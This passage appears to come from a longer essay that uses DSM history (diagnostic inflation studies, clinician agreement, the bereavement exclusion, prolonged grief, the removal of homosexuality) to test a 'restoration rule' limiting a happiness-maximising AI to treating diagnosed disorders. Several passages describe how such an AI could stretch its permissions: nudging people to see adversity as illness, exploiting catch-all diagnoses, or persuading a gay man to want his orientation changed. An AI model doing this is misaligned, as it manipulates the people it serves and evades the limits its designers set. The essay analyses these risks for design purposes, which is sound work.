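Many critics think the lists have grown steadily more inclusive. The best known is Allen Frances, who led the work on DSM-IV and accused its successor of "diagnostic hyperinflation". *Moving towards ICD-11 and DSM-V* (2009) reports that the number of diagnoses rose from 106 in the first edition to 365 in DSM-IV-TR, the 2000 revision. It also cites a reply by Zimmerman and Spitzer, who argue that almost all of the growth comes from dividing known conditions more finely. Such divisions do not increase the number of people an AI would be allowed to treat.

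Haslam (2016), in *Looping effects and the expanding concept of mental disorder*, asks how much of human life the diagnostic labels cover, rather than how many labels there are. He distinguishes two kinds of expansion. In horizontal expansion, the concept of disorder grows to include a new kind of condition. For example, DSM-III added social phobia in 1980, which covers social fears and extreme shyness that the anxieties listed in 1968 did not include. In vertical expansion, the concept grows to include milder cases of a condition already listed, for example when a diagnosis requires two of five symptoms instead of three. Haslam counts bipolar II disorder, which is milder than classic bipolar disorder, as vertical expansion.

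Under the restoration rule, horizontal expansion would let an AI alter parts of people's minds that it previously had to leave alone, while vertical expansion would let it treat people whose moods are closer to average. Haslam concluded that both had happened and that the inflation was "beyond dispute". But his evidence was a set of examples, and there are also examples of tightening, such as DSM-5's requirement of increased energy as well as elevated mood for a diagnosis of mania.

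### Reading the criteria and diagnosing the patients

Guy Boysen's *Revision of the DSM and Conceptual Expansion of Mental Illness* (2011) looked for an overall trend in the changes to diagnostic criteria. For 81 disorders, he judged whether each change would, in theory, let more or fewer people qualify. *Expansion of the Concept of Mental Disorder in the DSM–5* (Boysen and Ebersole, 2014) describes the method in detail. The method covers ten kinds of change, including the number of symptoms a diagnosis requires, how long they must last and how severe the wording is. Each change scores 1 if it would let more people qualify and −1 if it would let fewer, and a disorder's total shows whether its criteria became broader or narrower overall.

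Between DSM-III and DSM-IV-TR, 63 per cent of the disorders became more inclusive and 16 per cent more exclusive. Boysen and Ebersole repeated the comparison for 83 disorders in DSM-5. They found that 30 became more inclusive, 21 became more exclusive and 32 showed no net change, so the trend continued but was weaker. Major depression became more inclusive, with a score of 1. Generalized anxiety disorder (roughly, persistent and excessive worry) scored 0, meaning no net change. Panic disorder and social phobia became more exclusive, each scoring −1. New rules about how long symptoms must last tightened several of the anxiety diagnoses.

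These scores show the direction of a change but not its size, so cutting a month from the required duration counts the same as abolishing the requirement. Boysen and Ebersole acknowledge this limitation and that the coding involves subjective judgement.

Researchers can measure how many people a revision adds by diagnosing the same people under the old and new criteria. Fabiano and Haslam (2020), in *Diagnostic inflation in the DSM*, collected 123 studies that had done this with consecutive editions. For each disorder, they divided the rate of diagnosis under the later edition by the rate under the earlier one. If 10 per cent of a sample qualify under the old criteria and 15 per cent under the new, the ratio is 1.5. The average of the 476 ratios they pooled was 1.0, which means that, on average, revisions did not change the rate of diagnosis.

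An article on the study in Pursuit (2020), a University of Melbourne magazine, gives averages of 1.11 for DSM-III-R, 0.95 for DSM-IV and 1.01 for DSM-5, none of which differed reliably from 1.0. However, some individual disorders inflated, including attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and autism between DSM-III and DSM-III-R, and generalized anxiety disorder and several eating disorders between DSM-IV and DSM-5. A similar number deflated, including autism in DSM-5. The study, which Haslam helped to produce, is the best evidence against his own earlier claim as it applies to vertical expansion.

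Boysen's result and the average of 1.0 are compatible, because Boysen counts the disorders that changed, while Fabiano and Haslam measure how much rates changed. Suppose a revision loosens six of ten disorders, giving each a ratio of 1.05, tightens two, giving each a ratio of 0.85, and leaves two unchanged. By Boysen's method, 60 per cent of the disorders have become more inclusive and 20 per cent more exclusive, but the average ratio is 1.0.

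Loosening a criterion may also add very few diagnoses. If a committee adds an optional symptom to a list, most people who have that symptom may already have qualified through the others. Severely ill inpatients will usually meet both the old and the new criteria, so studies of them can miss diagnostic inflation among people on the borderline, whom an AI is most likely to misjudge.

The methods can give different results for the same diagnosis. For generalized anxiety disorder, Boysen and Ebersole found no net change in DSM-5, but Fabiano and Haslam found that more people qualified. A likely reason is that DSM-IV didn't allow the diagnosis if the worry occurred only during a mood disorder, and DSM-5 relaxed this rule. Boysen and Ebersole did not score this kind of rule, which excludes people because they have another disorder.

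Together, the studies make runaway inflation of existing diagnoses unlikely. They are weaker evidence against growth in the number of people an AI could treat, because an average across disorders gives a rare condition as much weight as a common one. If the criteria loosen for common disorders and tighten for rare ones, more people can qualify overall while the average stays at 1.0.

### What neither study measures

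Both methods need a disorder that appears in two consecutive editions, so neither can detect horizontal expansion. Boysen and Ebersole list several additions in DSM-5, including binge eating disorder and disruptive mood dysregulation disorder, a diagnosis for children with frequent temper outbursts. The committee added the latter to stop doctors diagnosing such children with bipolar disorder, but Boysen and Ebersole think doctors might use it to label even more of them. Both methods also start with DSM-III, because earlier editions had no precise criteria to compare, so they miss the changes between 1968 and 1980, including the addition of social phobia.

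Diagnoses can also increase while the criteria stay the same, because doctors apply them more loosely or because people come to see their troubles as symptoms. *Effects of diagnostic labels on perceptions of marginal cases of mental ill-health* describes critics who blame social media and awareness campaigns rather than the manuals. *Revisiting the Semantic Severity of Anxiety and Depression* (2025) describes a possible cycle in which high estimates of mental illness prompt campaigns, the campaigns encourage people to interpret adversity as illness, and the next estimates are higher. This is a hypothesis, not an established trend. If it is right, an AI whose conversations encourage people to interpret adversity as illness could widen its own permissions.

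In *Overdiagnosis and Diagnostic Chaos*, the psychiatrist Ronald Pies cites Fabiano and Haslam in defence of his profession, but he is only partly right to do so. Their study is a good answer to the charge that the DSM's criteria keep getting looser, but overdiagnosis can have other causes, and the criteria may have been too loose from the start. Boysen and Ebersole cite research that put the share of young adults who have ever had a mental disorder above 60 per cent. If that is right, an AI that followed the manual could at some point have altered the minds of most people in that generation.

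### Whether clinicians agree

The usual measure of agreement between clinicians is kappa, which corrects for the agreement they would reach by chance. If they agree on a share *p* of patients and would agree on a share *c* by chance:

kappa = (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

Before publishing DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association ran field trials in which two clinicians interviewed each patient separately. Darrel Regier and colleagues reported the results in 2013. Agreement between the clinicians (kappa) was 0.28 for major depression and 0.20 for generalized anxiety disorder. Florian Seemüller, in the collection *DSM-5* (2013), calls the reliability of the depression criteria "very disappointing". In the same trials, agreement was higher for bipolar I disorder (0.56) and post-traumatic stress disorder (0.67).

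Suppose two clinicians each diagnose depression in 30 of the same 100 patients. By chance they would agree on about 58 (9 whom both diagnose and 49 whom neither does). With a kappa of 0.28, they would agree on about 70, but the second clinician would confirm only about 15 of the first's 30 diagnoses. Under the restoration rule, whether an AI could alter the mood of the other 15 patients would depend on which clinician it followed.

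Some of this disagreement comes from the patients, who may describe themselves differently on another day. Much of it probably comes from the interviews, because clinicians agree better when they all ask the same questions. In *Test-retest reliability of the computer-assisted DIA-X-5 interview for mental disorders* (2020), 60 people had the same structured interview twice. Kappa was 0.77 for major depression and 0.71 for generalized anxiety disorder. (Hoyer, Voss and colleagues (2020), in *Correction to*, fixed errors in the article's text, but the counts of matching diagnoses do give these kappas.) For social anxiety disorder, the newer name for social phobia, kappa was only 0.29. Of the 16 people who received that diagnosis at least once, only four received it both times.

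A standard interview helps, but the choice of interview may affect the diagnosis. Gizmodo's *‘Gold Standard’ for Mental Health Diagnosis May Leave Patients Miscategorized, Study Finds* reports on a meta-analysis of 57 studies, which found that essentially identical interviews can produce different diagnoses for the same patient. Small changes in wording can matter a good deal. Boysen and Ebersole describe a study that varied how much of the day a depressed mood had to last. Five per cent of people said yes when the question required "all day", 9 per cent for "most of the day", and 12 per cent for "half of the day".

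An AI could ask everyone the same questions, and its copies might then agree almost perfectly, which would meet the rule's need for consistent application. But somebody would still have to choose the questions, and if they chose badly, every copy would make the same mistake.

### Happiness as a disorder

In 1992 the psychologist Richard Bentall published a mock proposal to add happiness to the diagnostic manuals as "major affective disorder, pleasant type". He argued that happiness is statistically abnormal, has a recognisable cluster of symptoms and probably reflects abnormal activity in the nervous system. It also distorts thinking, since happy people overestimate their control over events and judge their own achievements too favourably. He dismissed the remaining objection, that nobody minds being happy, as scientifically irrelevant.

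Bentall's joke is aimed at psychiatrists who think they can identify disorders without relying on values. It is a good objection to anyone who treats rarity or unusual brain activity as proof of disorder, but a weaker one to Boorse and Wakefield, because rarity doesn't make something a dysfunction. According to the theories of mood described earlier, a person who is happy because life is going well has a mood system that is working properly.

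Under DSM-III-R, the edition in use when Bentall jokingly proposed classifying happiness as a disorder, ordinary happiness doesn't qualify because it involves neither distress nor disability, unless it makes people reckless enough to put themselves in danger. Under DSM-5, distress and disability are only usual features of a disorder, so happiness is ruled out only if it doesn't reflect a dysfunction. DSM-5 also excludes expectable responses to stressors and losses, but it doesn't mention responses to good news. An AI that applied the DSM-5 definition with a poor theory of dysfunction might therefore treat a bride's joy at her wedding as something to correct.

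But the DSM-5 definition is better at ruling out wireheading. DSM-III-R and DSM-IV require harm or a risk of it, so, like Wakefield's analysis, they give an AI little reason to call comfortable bliss a disorder. Under DSM-5, such bliss can count as a disorder if the mood system has stopped working.

### What the current manual would have allowed

If a rule refers to the "current" manual, its content changes whenever the American Psychiatric Association revises the text, which it can now do between editions. In January 2026 a committee of the association published proposals for future versions of the manual to give more attention to biological markers, patients' everyday functioning and quality of life, and their social circumstances. In Britain, the government commissioned an independent review in December 2025, chaired by the psychologist Peter Fonagy, of the rising demand for mental health,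 ADHD and autism services, including whether overdiagnosis contributes to it.

Past editions give some idea of how much an AI's permissions could change. The table shows which of the main mood and anxiety diagnoses the same patients would receive under four editions, excluding catch-all diagnoses.

| Patient | 1968 (DSM-II) | 1980 (DSM-III) | 1994 (DSM-IV) | 2022 (DSM-5-TR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
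| A woman has had constant worry, tension and poor sleep for three months. | May treat, as anxiety neurosis | May treat, since one month is enough | May not treat until six months | May not treat until six months |
| A man has avoided company for years out of a fear that he considers excessive. | No clear diagnosis | May treat, as social phobia | May treat | May treat |
| Another man has the same fear but considers it reasonable. | No clear diagnosis | May not treat | May not treat | May treat, if the AI thinks the fear out of proportion |
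| A woman has had low mood and poor sleep for two weeks after losing her job. | May treat, if her reaction seems excessive | May not treat | May not treat | May not treat |

A new edition of the DSM can narrow what the AI may do as well as widen it. The worried woman qualifies for a diagnosis under DSM-III (1980) but not under DSM-IV (1994). Under DSM-II (1968), the AI would have had almost no rule to follow, because that edition gave short descriptions instead of criteria and left the AI to decide for itself what counted as an excessive reaction.

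The most troubling change, noted in *Have the concepts of ‘anxiety’ and ‘depression’ been normalized or pathologized?* (2023), is that DSM-5 no longer requires patients with some anxiety disorders to recognise their anxiety as unreasonable. This is sensible if a clinician knows the patient well, since some people with severe phobias can't see how exaggerated their fears are. But it also removes a point at which the patient's own judgement could have stopped an AI from intervening.

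Earlier editions also allowed psychiatrists to treat some kinds of good mood. DSM-II included a "cyclothymic" personality, marked by swings between gloom and elation. The elated periods could appear as warmth, ambition and optimism, and the doctor could record the person's mood as characteristically elated. An AI bound to that edition might have calmed a cheerful man whose high spirits had no obvious cause. Under DSM-5-TR, someone who has a period of unusually high mood and energy but has never been depressed gets a catch-all diagnosis only if the period causes significant distress or impairment.

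An AI treating depression could take full remission as its end point, which DSM-5-TR defines as two months without significant symptoms. A patient whose symptoms drop from five to four no longer meets the full criteria, but the manual counts this as only partial remission. Full remission would be a clearer limit than Boorse's definition provides, although a patient without symptoms might still be less cheerful than they were before they became ill.

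The catch-all diagnoses leave a much larger gap. The woman who lost her job doesn't have major depression, but low mood and one other symptom for two weeks can qualify as an "other specified" depressive disorder in DSM-5-TR if they cause clinically significant distress or impairment. DSM-III and DSM-IV had similar residual categories. Boysen and Ebersole left these diagnoses out of their comparison, but Zagaria and Zennaro included them because clinicians use them so widely. They let a doctor treat a patient who plainly needs help but fits no named disorder. An AI with the goal of making people happier could use them to treat almost any distress it judged significant. Its designers would therefore have to exclude them and accept that the AI would turn away some people who are seriously ill.

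## Follow-up studies at the border between grief and depression

Earlier editions of the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual classed a brief, fairly mild depression soon after losing someone as normal grief. DSM-5 dropped this rule in 2013, after years of argument, so an AI bound to the current manual would have gained permission to treat people it previously had to leave alone. The line between grief and depression is one of the few disputed boundaries in psychiatry that researchers have tested by following people to see who became ill again.

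### The bereavement exclusion

The psychiatrist Paula Clayton and her colleagues interviewed 109 widows and widowers in the early 1970s. A month after the death, 35 per cent met the criteria for depression, and a third of those stayed depressed for at least a year (recounted in Zisook and Kendler, 2007, *Is bereavement-related depression different than non-bereavement-related depression?*). But most cases were fairly mild, and Clayton warned against diagnosing depression too readily in the first year.

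DSM-III followed her advice in 1980. "A full depressive syndrome is a normal reaction to such a loss", it stated, and clinicians were generally to diagnose depression only if the symptoms were still present two or three months after the death or had features unusual in grief. DSM-IV set the limit at two months. Under this rule, known as the bereavement exclusion, a bereaved person with five symptoms of depression had the disorder only if the symptoms lasted longer than two months or included one of these complications:

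- marked difficulty in functioning
- a morbid preoccupation with being worthless
- suicidal thoughts
- psychotic symptoms
- marked slowing of movement and speech

The manual made allowances for grief even here. Hearing the dead person's voice did not count as psychotic, and feeling that one would be better off dead, or should have died too, did not count as suicidal.

DSM-IV's exclusion was probably narrower than the one in DSM-III-R, the 1987 edition. Discover's *Depressed or Bereaved? (Part 1)* describes how Wakefield and his colleagues sorted 156 bereaved people by both sets of criteria. Clinicians had generally read DSM-III-R as requiring two complications before grief counted as depression, while DSM-IV required only one.

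Bereavement was the only misfortune with its own exclusion. A man with the same symptoms after a divorce had major depression, and an AI could have treated him after two weeks. Zisook and Kendler cite estimates that the death of a close relative multiplies the odds of becoming depressed by 16, an assault by 15 and a divorce or break-up by about 12. It is hard to see why the same response should be normal after a death but a disorder after an assault or a divorce.

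### Two ways to be consistent

Wakefield proposed extending the exclusion to other losses. In 2007 he and his colleagues used the National Comorbidity Survey of the American population to compare uncomplicated depression after a death with uncomplicated depression after other losses. The two groups differed on only two of 18 measures. People who had suffered other losses were more impaired but had fewer suicidal thoughts. Wakefield reasoned that if the two kinds of depression are so alike, both are normal.

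In *Differences Between Bereavement-Related Depression and Depression Related to Other Stressful Life Events*, Kendler, Myers and Zisook (2008) used a similar finding to question whether there should be an exclusion for bereavement at all. They studied twins in Virginia and identified 82 cases of depression after a death. These cases resembled depression after other events in duration, severity, risk of recurrence, and rate of depression in the other twin. The features described in the DSM as typical of normal grief were just as common after other misfortunes.

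Kendler and his colleagues found seven differences in about 30 comparisons. For example, bereaved people felt guilty much less often and were less likely to seek treatment. Some of these differences may be due to chance, but the study could also have missed others. They estimated that it had a 97 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized difference on measures such as episode length, but only a 34 per cent chance of detecting a small one.

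Both sides therefore agree that depression after a death is much like depression after another serious misfortune. This is a good reason for an AI to make the same choice for the widow and the divorced man, but it doesn't show whether the AI should treat both or neither. To find out, researchers would have to compare uncomplicated depressions with depressions that everyone accepts as disorders.

### Which depressions come back

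Wakefield and Schmitz (2013), in *When does depression become a disorder?*, made that comparison using the Epidemiologic Catchment Area Study, which interviewed Americans twice, about a year apart. They called a past depression uncomplicated if it had lasted no more than two months and had not involved suicidal or psychotic thoughts, marked slowing or feelings of worthlessness. At the second interview, 3.4 per cent of people with a history of uncomplicated depression had recently been depressed, compared with 14.6 per cent of people whose past depression had been complicated and 1.7 per cent of people who had never been depressed. The difference between 3.4 and 1.7 per cent could have been due to chance. Wakefield and Schmitz (2014) later argued, in *Predictive validation of single‐episode uncomplicated depression as a benign subtype*, that a single uncomplicated episode is benign.

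The recurrence figures are strong evidence that most uncomplicated depressions don't lead to further trouble, but weaker evidence that they are normal. A broken leg usually heals and doesn't break again, but it is still an injury. The definition of uncomplicated depression also leaves out the cause. A depression that began for no reason and ended within six weeks would count as uncomplicated, although on Wakefield's own account a mood system that produces depression with nothing to respond to has probably failed.

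Wakefield and Schmitz sorted people after their depressions had ended, so they knew which ones had lasted less than two months. An AI talking to someone who is depressed four weeks after a death could check for suicidal thoughts and the other complications, but it would have to guess how long the depression would last. The uncomplicated group may also look so healthy partly because it contains only people who recovered quickly.

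*Bereavement and the Diagnosis of Major Depressive Episode* (Gilman, Breslau and colleagues, 2012) tested the exclusion as written in DSM-IV. It used a survey of 43,093 American adults, 8,626 of whom had at some point had enough symptoms for a diagnosis of depression. DSM-IV excluded 196 of these people because of bereavement. Another 566 had become depressed after a death but qualified for the diagnosis because of a complication. The researchers then looked at who was depressed during the next three years.

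| Group at the first interview | Odds of depression in the next three years, compared with people whose depression was unrelated to a death |
|---|---|
| Never depressed | 0.21 |
| Depressed after a death, excluded by DSM-IV | 0.33 |
| Depressed after a death, with a complication | 0.46 |

The excluded group did much better than people with ordinary depression, as Wakefield would expect. They had also had fewer lifetime episodes and sought treatment far less often. But both were also true of the bereaved people with complications, whom DSM-IV classed as ill. Gilman and colleagues found no reliable difference in later depression between the two bereaved groups, and concluded that the DSM-IV criteria can't distinguish normal grief from grief that has become a disorder.

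The excluded group had only 196 people, so the result is too imprecise to settle the matter. The plausible range for their odds runs from 0.16 to 0.65, which includes the figures for both other groups. Excluded people didn't differ reliably from people who had never been depressed or from people DSM-IV classed as ill, so both defenders and critics of the exclusion can cite the result.

Wakefield and Schmitz objected in a letter that the study had included people with several episodes and had not used a survey question about feeling worthless to identify complications. *Dr Gilman and Colleagues Reply* (Gilman, 2013) answers these criticisms. Gilman and colleagues had already conceded in the original article that the survey couldn't detect every complication, so some people with complicated grief ended up in the excluded group. That would have made the two bereaved groups look more alike than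 they are.

### What would validate the boundary

More data of this kind might not end the argument, because the two sides disagree about what would count as evidence of a disorder. In 1970 the psychiatrists Eli Robins and Samuel Guze proposed checking a diagnosis against outside evidence, such as family history and the course of the illness. Zisook and Kendler use an expanded version that also counts response to treatment. In their review of studies published up to 2006, depression after a death resembled other depression on most of these measures. It tended to persist, was associated with poor health and weak social support, and disturbed sleep in similar ways. The evidence on family history and previous depression was mixed.

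Most of those studies, however, included everyone who became depressed after a death, not just the people DSM-IV excluded, as Zisook and Kendler acknowledge. The ideal study would compare uncomplicated depression in the first two months after a death with equally brief and mild depression unrelated to a death, but they found no such study.

The findings on severity are also hard to interpret. Gilman and colleagues found that excluded people were less impaired than others with depression, but they also describe a study by Corruble and colleagues in which excluded people were more severely depressed than the comparison patients. Corruble's subjects had all sought treatment, and bereaved people who go to a psychiatrist within weeks are probably worse off than those who don't.

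An AI deciding whether to treat a bereaved person would have limited evidence about how well treatment works. All five trials that Zisook and Kendler reviewed reported that antidepressants worked about as well in bereaved people as in other depressed patients. But only one had a placebo group, and only one, with 22 patients, treated people within about two months of a death. Grief usually eases during that period, so without a placebo group some of the apparent benefit may be due to time passing. Even if a drug clearly worked, that wouldn't prove that grief is a disorder, just as aspirin's effect on fever doesn't prove that fever is one.

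Wakefield gives most weight to whether a depression fits the person's circumstances, because he thinks a disorder requires a dysfunction as well as harm. Gilman and colleagues see this reliance on circumstances as a reason to drop the whole system of exclusions and exceptions. Applying that system requires a clinician to decide whether a loss caused the symptoms and whether the response was proportionate, but the DSM is supposed to describe symptoms without assuming causes. An AI's designers might prefer a checklist for the same reason. But if the checklist leaves out circumstances, the AI couldn't tell a widow's despair from the same despair in someone whose life is going well.

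Depression with an understandable cause isn't necessarily short. *Life events and treatment prognosis for depression* pooled data on 2,858 patients in treatment. Those who reported three or more major life events in the previous six months had symptom scores about 30 per cent higher after three or four months than those who reported none. Much of the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for the depression's initial severity and the patients' backgrounds and social support. Still, an AI shouldn't assume that someone will recover soon just because they have a good reason to be miserable.

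### The decision of 2013

DSM-5 replaced the exclusion with a note that a serious loss, such as a death, financial ruin or a grave illness, can produce symptoms that resemble depression. Clinicians should use their judgement, considering the person's history and culture, to decide whether depression is also present. According to a footnote, grief is mainly a feeling of emptiness and loss that comes in waves, often with reminders of the dead person, and the grieving person can still feel some pleasure or humour. In depression, low mood is more constant and self-criticism more general. A grieving person who thinks about death usually thinks about joining the one who died, while a depressed person who does so feels undeserving of life or unable to bear the pain.

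One of the reasons the manual's editors gave for the change was that bereavement is a severe stress that can bring on depression in a vulnerable person. *Toward psychiatry as a ‘human’ science of mind* objects that clinicians can't observe vulnerability or infer from a list of symptoms which mourners have it. Psychiatric News' *Grief, Major Depression, and the Bereavement Exclusion* (2014) reports a defence by Ronald Pies, who argued that depression soon after a death doesn't differ substantially from other depression in its symptoms, course or outcome. He also thinks that grief and depression are distinct, and that clinicians can therefore diagnose depression without treating grief as an illness.

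Wakefield still thinks the decision was wrong. In New England Psychologist's *Jury’s still out on omission of bereavement exclusion*, he warns that false diagnoses bring stigma and needless antidepressants, which can dull good feelings as well as bad ones. Discover's *Depressed or Bereaved? (Part 2)* reports Kendler's answer that a good psychiatrist wouldn't treat normal, uncomplicated grief as depression, then asks why anyone would design a system that good psychiatrists have to ignore. That objection is more serious for an AI, because the restoration rule relies on the diagnosis to restrain a system whose goal is to make people happier. If the AI needs good judgement to hold back when the diagnosis allows treatment, the diagnosis isn't restraining it.

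According to *Mental, behavioral and neurodevelopmental disorders in the ICD-11*, the World Health Organization's manual still rules out a depressive episode if bereavement better accounts for the symptoms. The choice of manual might therefore determine whether the same widow is open to treatment or protected from it.

### Prolonged grief disorder

While psychiatrists argued over depression, Prigerson, Horowitz and colleagues (2009) proposed a diagnosis for grief itself in *Prolonged Grief Disorder*. They based their criteria on intense yearning for the dead person, and suggested waiting six months after the death to avoid diagnosing people whose grief would ease by itself. DSM-5 included a version only as a condition for further study, with a wait of 12 months. DSM-5-TR made prolonged grief disorder a full diagnosis in 2022. The diagnosis requires at least 12 months since the death (six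 for children), near-daily yearning or preoccupation with the dead person during the past month, and at least three further symptoms, such as numbness or a sense that life is meaningless. The grief must also exceed what the person's culture or religion expects.

Estimates of how many bereaved people have the condition vary widely. A 2017 meta-analysis led by Marie Lundorff, using older criteria, estimated that about one in ten bereaved adults had it. *Longitudinal Trajectories of Grief Before and After Bereavement*, a Chinese pilot study, found it in 16.7 per cent of 60 people after six months, which is sooner than DSM-5-TR allows the diagnosis. *War and Bereavement* found it in 34.6 per cent of 179 bereaved survivors of war. Differences in how the person died and what else the survivors went through probably explain part of this variation.

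Therapy aimed at grief has some of the best evidence. In a 2016 trial led by Katherine Shear, 395 adults with lasting, severe grief received this therapy, the antidepressant citalopram, both or neither. About 83 per cent of those given the therapy and a placebo pill improved, against 55 per cent of those given only the placebo. Adding citalopram to the therapy did not improve the grief further, but it did reduce symptoms of depression. This difference matters because the two conditions often occur together. *Prevalence and correlates of prolonged grief disorder symptom severity* cites a meta-analysis in which 63 per cent of people with severe prolonged grief also had severe depression. An AI that relied on drugs could relieve the depression but leave the grief much as it was, which was one of the fears *Prolonged grief* raised about the 2013 changes.

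Under the restoration rule, the 12-month wait protects ordinary mourning only if the AI can't treat the same person for depression. *Interpersonal Psychotherapy for Bereavement-Related Major Depressive Disorder in Japan* describes a man who thought constantly about his dead mother and blamed himself for not preventing her death. It was too early to diagnose a grief disorder, but he met the DSM-5 criteria for major depression, so his doctors could treat him, which was probably good for him. An AI could use the same diagnosis to start treating many other mourners two weeks after a death. If it shortened mourning for enough of them, it could also change the cultural standard used to diagnose prolonged grief.

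### A widow four weeks after a death

Suppose a woman's husband died four weeks ago. For most of that time she has felt low, had little interest in things, slept badly, eaten little and been unable to concentrate. She finds work difficult but manages it, and doesn't feel worthless or suicidal. The table shows whether an AI could treat her for depression, and how the answer changes with the details.

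| Her situation | DSM-IV | DSM-5 | Wakefield's analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | May not treat | May treat, if it judges that she is depressed as well as grieving | May not treat, unless something suggests a dysfunction |
| She also feels she should have died with him | May not treat | May treat, on the same condition | Probably may not treat |
| She is planning to kill herself | May treat | May treat | Probably may treat, since the plan suggests a dysfunction |
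| Nine weeks have passed and nothing has changed | May treat | May treat | Depends on whether her mood still responds to events |
| Her husband left her instead of dying | May treat | May treat, on the same condition | May not treat, unless something suggests a dysfunction |

By Clayton's figures, about 35 of 100 people widowed a month ago would be depressed, and about 12 of those would stay depressed for at least a year. An AI following DSM-5 could treat all 35 at once, including some 23 who would recover within the year. DSM-IV would make it wait about a month before treating the uncomplicated cases, including those among the 12. That delay seems fairly minor compared with the benefit of leaving the others alone, provided that the AI checks on people while it waits. Wakefield's analysis sets no time limit on the wait, so an AI that mistook a dysfunction for grief could go on refusing to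 help.

Better prediction would reduce both kinds of mistake. Zisook and Kendler cite a study of widows and widowers six to eight weeks after their spouse's death. Of those with no history of depression, 13 per cent were depressed, compared with 46 per cent of those who had been depressed at least twice before. An AI could offer help sooner to a widow with such a history, but it would then be acting on her risk, which the restoration rule doesn't allow unless she already has a disorder.

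The worst mistake would be to withhold help from someone who was about to kill herself. In one early study that Zisook and Kendler describe, 7 per cent of recently widowed people with depression expressed suicidal thoughts, and such thoughts didn't become less common over the first year. Suicidal thoughts are a complication under DSM-IV, so the exclusion doesn't stop an AI from treating someone who has them, but the AI may not find out about them. If it decides early on that a widow is only grieving, it may stop asking questions, or take a remark about being better off dead as ordinary grief, which it can be under DSM-IV, even if she means it literally.

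The designers should therefore keep the response to suicide risk separate from the diagnosis. An AI can ask a widow directly whether she is thinking of killing herself, stay in contact, call someone who can be with her, and help her put dangerous medicines out of reach. None of this alters her mood with drugs or electrodes, so the AI can do it before anyone decides whether she has a disorder.

If the AI does treat her depression, full remission would be the wrong end point, because even a healthy woman would be sad just after her husband's death. Restoring her to normal function would mean leaving her with ordinary grief, but a treatment that relieves her depression may also reduce that grief.

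## Diagnoses of sexual desire, from homosexuality to flibanserin

Even psychiatrists who disagree about when grief becomes depression largely agree that recovery means having a mood that responds to events again. They have never had the same agreement about sexual desire. Desire sometimes responds to events, as when someone stops wanting a partner who treats them badly. But it also has an object and a strength, and an AI can't return a person's desire to normal without a standard for both. A man's attraction to men isn't a judgement about his circumstances that could be mistaken, and biology doesn't settle whether a woman should want sex every day or never.

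### How homosexuality left the DSM

The first DSM, in 1952, classed homosexuality as a "sociopathic personality disturbance", and the 1968 edition called it a "sexual deviation". Drescher (2015), in *Out of DSM*, attributes this largely to psychoanalysts influenced by Sandor Rado. Rado thought heterosexuality was the only biological norm and gay people had a phobia of the other sex caused by inadequate parenting. Analysts who built on his theory claimed cures that nobody properly verified.

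Much of the evidence that homosexuality was a disorder came from patients. In 1957 the psychologist Evelyn Hooker published a study of 30 gay and 30 heterosexual men, none of them psychiatric patients. Experts assessed the men without knowing who was gay and found no difference between the groups, according to Psychiatric News' *Courageous Actions Led to Removal of Homosexuality as a Diagnosis in DSM*. This was good evidence against the belief that gay men are generally disturbed, but it couldn't refute the view that the attraction itself was the disorder, because on that view even a contented gay man was ill.

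After gay activists disrupted its annual meetings in 1970 and 1971, the American Psychiatric Association began to reconsider its diagnosis of homosexuality. Robert Spitzer reviewed the other diagnoses and concluded that almost all of them regularly involved distress or generally impaired social functioning, while homosexuality often involved neither. Many of his colleagues still regarded heterosexuality as the best way to function. Spitzer replied that if falling short of the best were a disorder, psychiatrists would also have to diagnose racism, religious fanaticism and male chauvinism (Zachar and Kendler, 2012, *The removal of pluto from the class of planets and homosexuality*). The restoration rule relies on the same distinction when it forbids an AI to treat people merely for being less than ideal.

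On 15 December 1973 the association's trustees voted to remove the diagnosis, with 13 in favour, two abstentions and four absences, according to Time. Opponents collected 234 signatures and forced a referendum in 1974. Members upheld the decision by 5,854 votes to 3,810, with 367 abstentions, according to The New York Times. Drescher objects to the popular story that psychiatrists voted on whether homosexuality is an illness, since they voted only on whether they supported the trustees' decision. The difference would hardly matter for an AI bound to the manual, which might have kept its permission to change people's orientation if just over 1,000 of the trustees' supporters had voted the other way.

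### Unwanted desires

The trustees replaced homosexuality with a narrower diagnosis, "sexual orientation disturbance". The American Psychiatric Association's *Homosexuality and Sexual Orientation Disturbance* (1973) applied it to people attracted mainly to their own sex who were disturbed by their orientation, were in conflict with it, or wished to change it. Under this wording, wishing to change was enough for a diagnosis, so an AI following the restoration rule could have gained permission to change a gay man's desires by persuading him to want the change.

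Drescher thinks the new diagnosis legitimised conversion therapy, which tries to make gay people heterosexual. In 1980, DSM-III replaced the diagnosis with "ego-dystonic homosexuality", which likewise covered people unhappy about being gay. Critics asked whether psychiatrists should also diagnose people of colour unhappy about their race, or short people unhappy about their height. The association dropped the category in 1987. The World Health Organization (WHO) stopped listing homosexuality itself in 1990 but added a similar category for unwanted orientations. *Proposed declassification of disease categories related to sexual orientation* later recommended deleting that category too, and the WHO's current manual, ICD-11, doesn't include it.

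These diagnoses describe a conflict between what a man desires and what he thinks of his desires. An AI could end the conflict by making him attracted to women or by helping him to stop feeling ashamed. Either way, he would no longer meet the criteria. His distress shows that something is wrong, but not whether the AI should change his desires or his view of them. If the AI's designers had told it that heterosexuality was normal function, it would change his orientation.

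### What Boorse and Wakefield imply

Neither of the main accounts of dysfunction clearly protects a gay man. A system that directs desire only towards one's own sex presumably contributes less to reproduction than is typical, so exclusive homosexuality looks like a disease on Boorse's theory, unless the theory compares gay people only with one another. Boorse's view that a disease needn't be bad or need treatment is a reasonable defence in medicine, where a doctor needs some further reason to intervene. It doesn't help if an AI is trying to make people happier and is held back only by the absence of disease, because that AI already has a reason to intervene.

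For Wakefield, a disorder must also cause harm. As he reconstructs Spitzer's reasoning, overpopulation and contraception had led society to value sexual relationships more for mutual satisfaction than for producing children. Gay couples can have that satisfaction, so on this reasoning the only harm homosexuality brings them is inflicted by other people. In *The diagnostic status of homosexuality in DSM-III* (1981), Spitzer described the issue as a value judgement about heterosexuality.

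This gives the right answer, but in a country that prized having children above all else, the same reasoning could count homosexuality as harmful. Boorse also accused Spitzer of inconsistency for counting the pain of social disapproval as harm when assessing other unusual sexual interests but not homosexuality. Wakefield accepts that criticism but thinks the central argument survives it. Boorse maintains that the harm condition doesn't let psychiatry avoid the question of dysfunction, though he leaves his argument for another paper.

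### What the 1968 manual would have allowed

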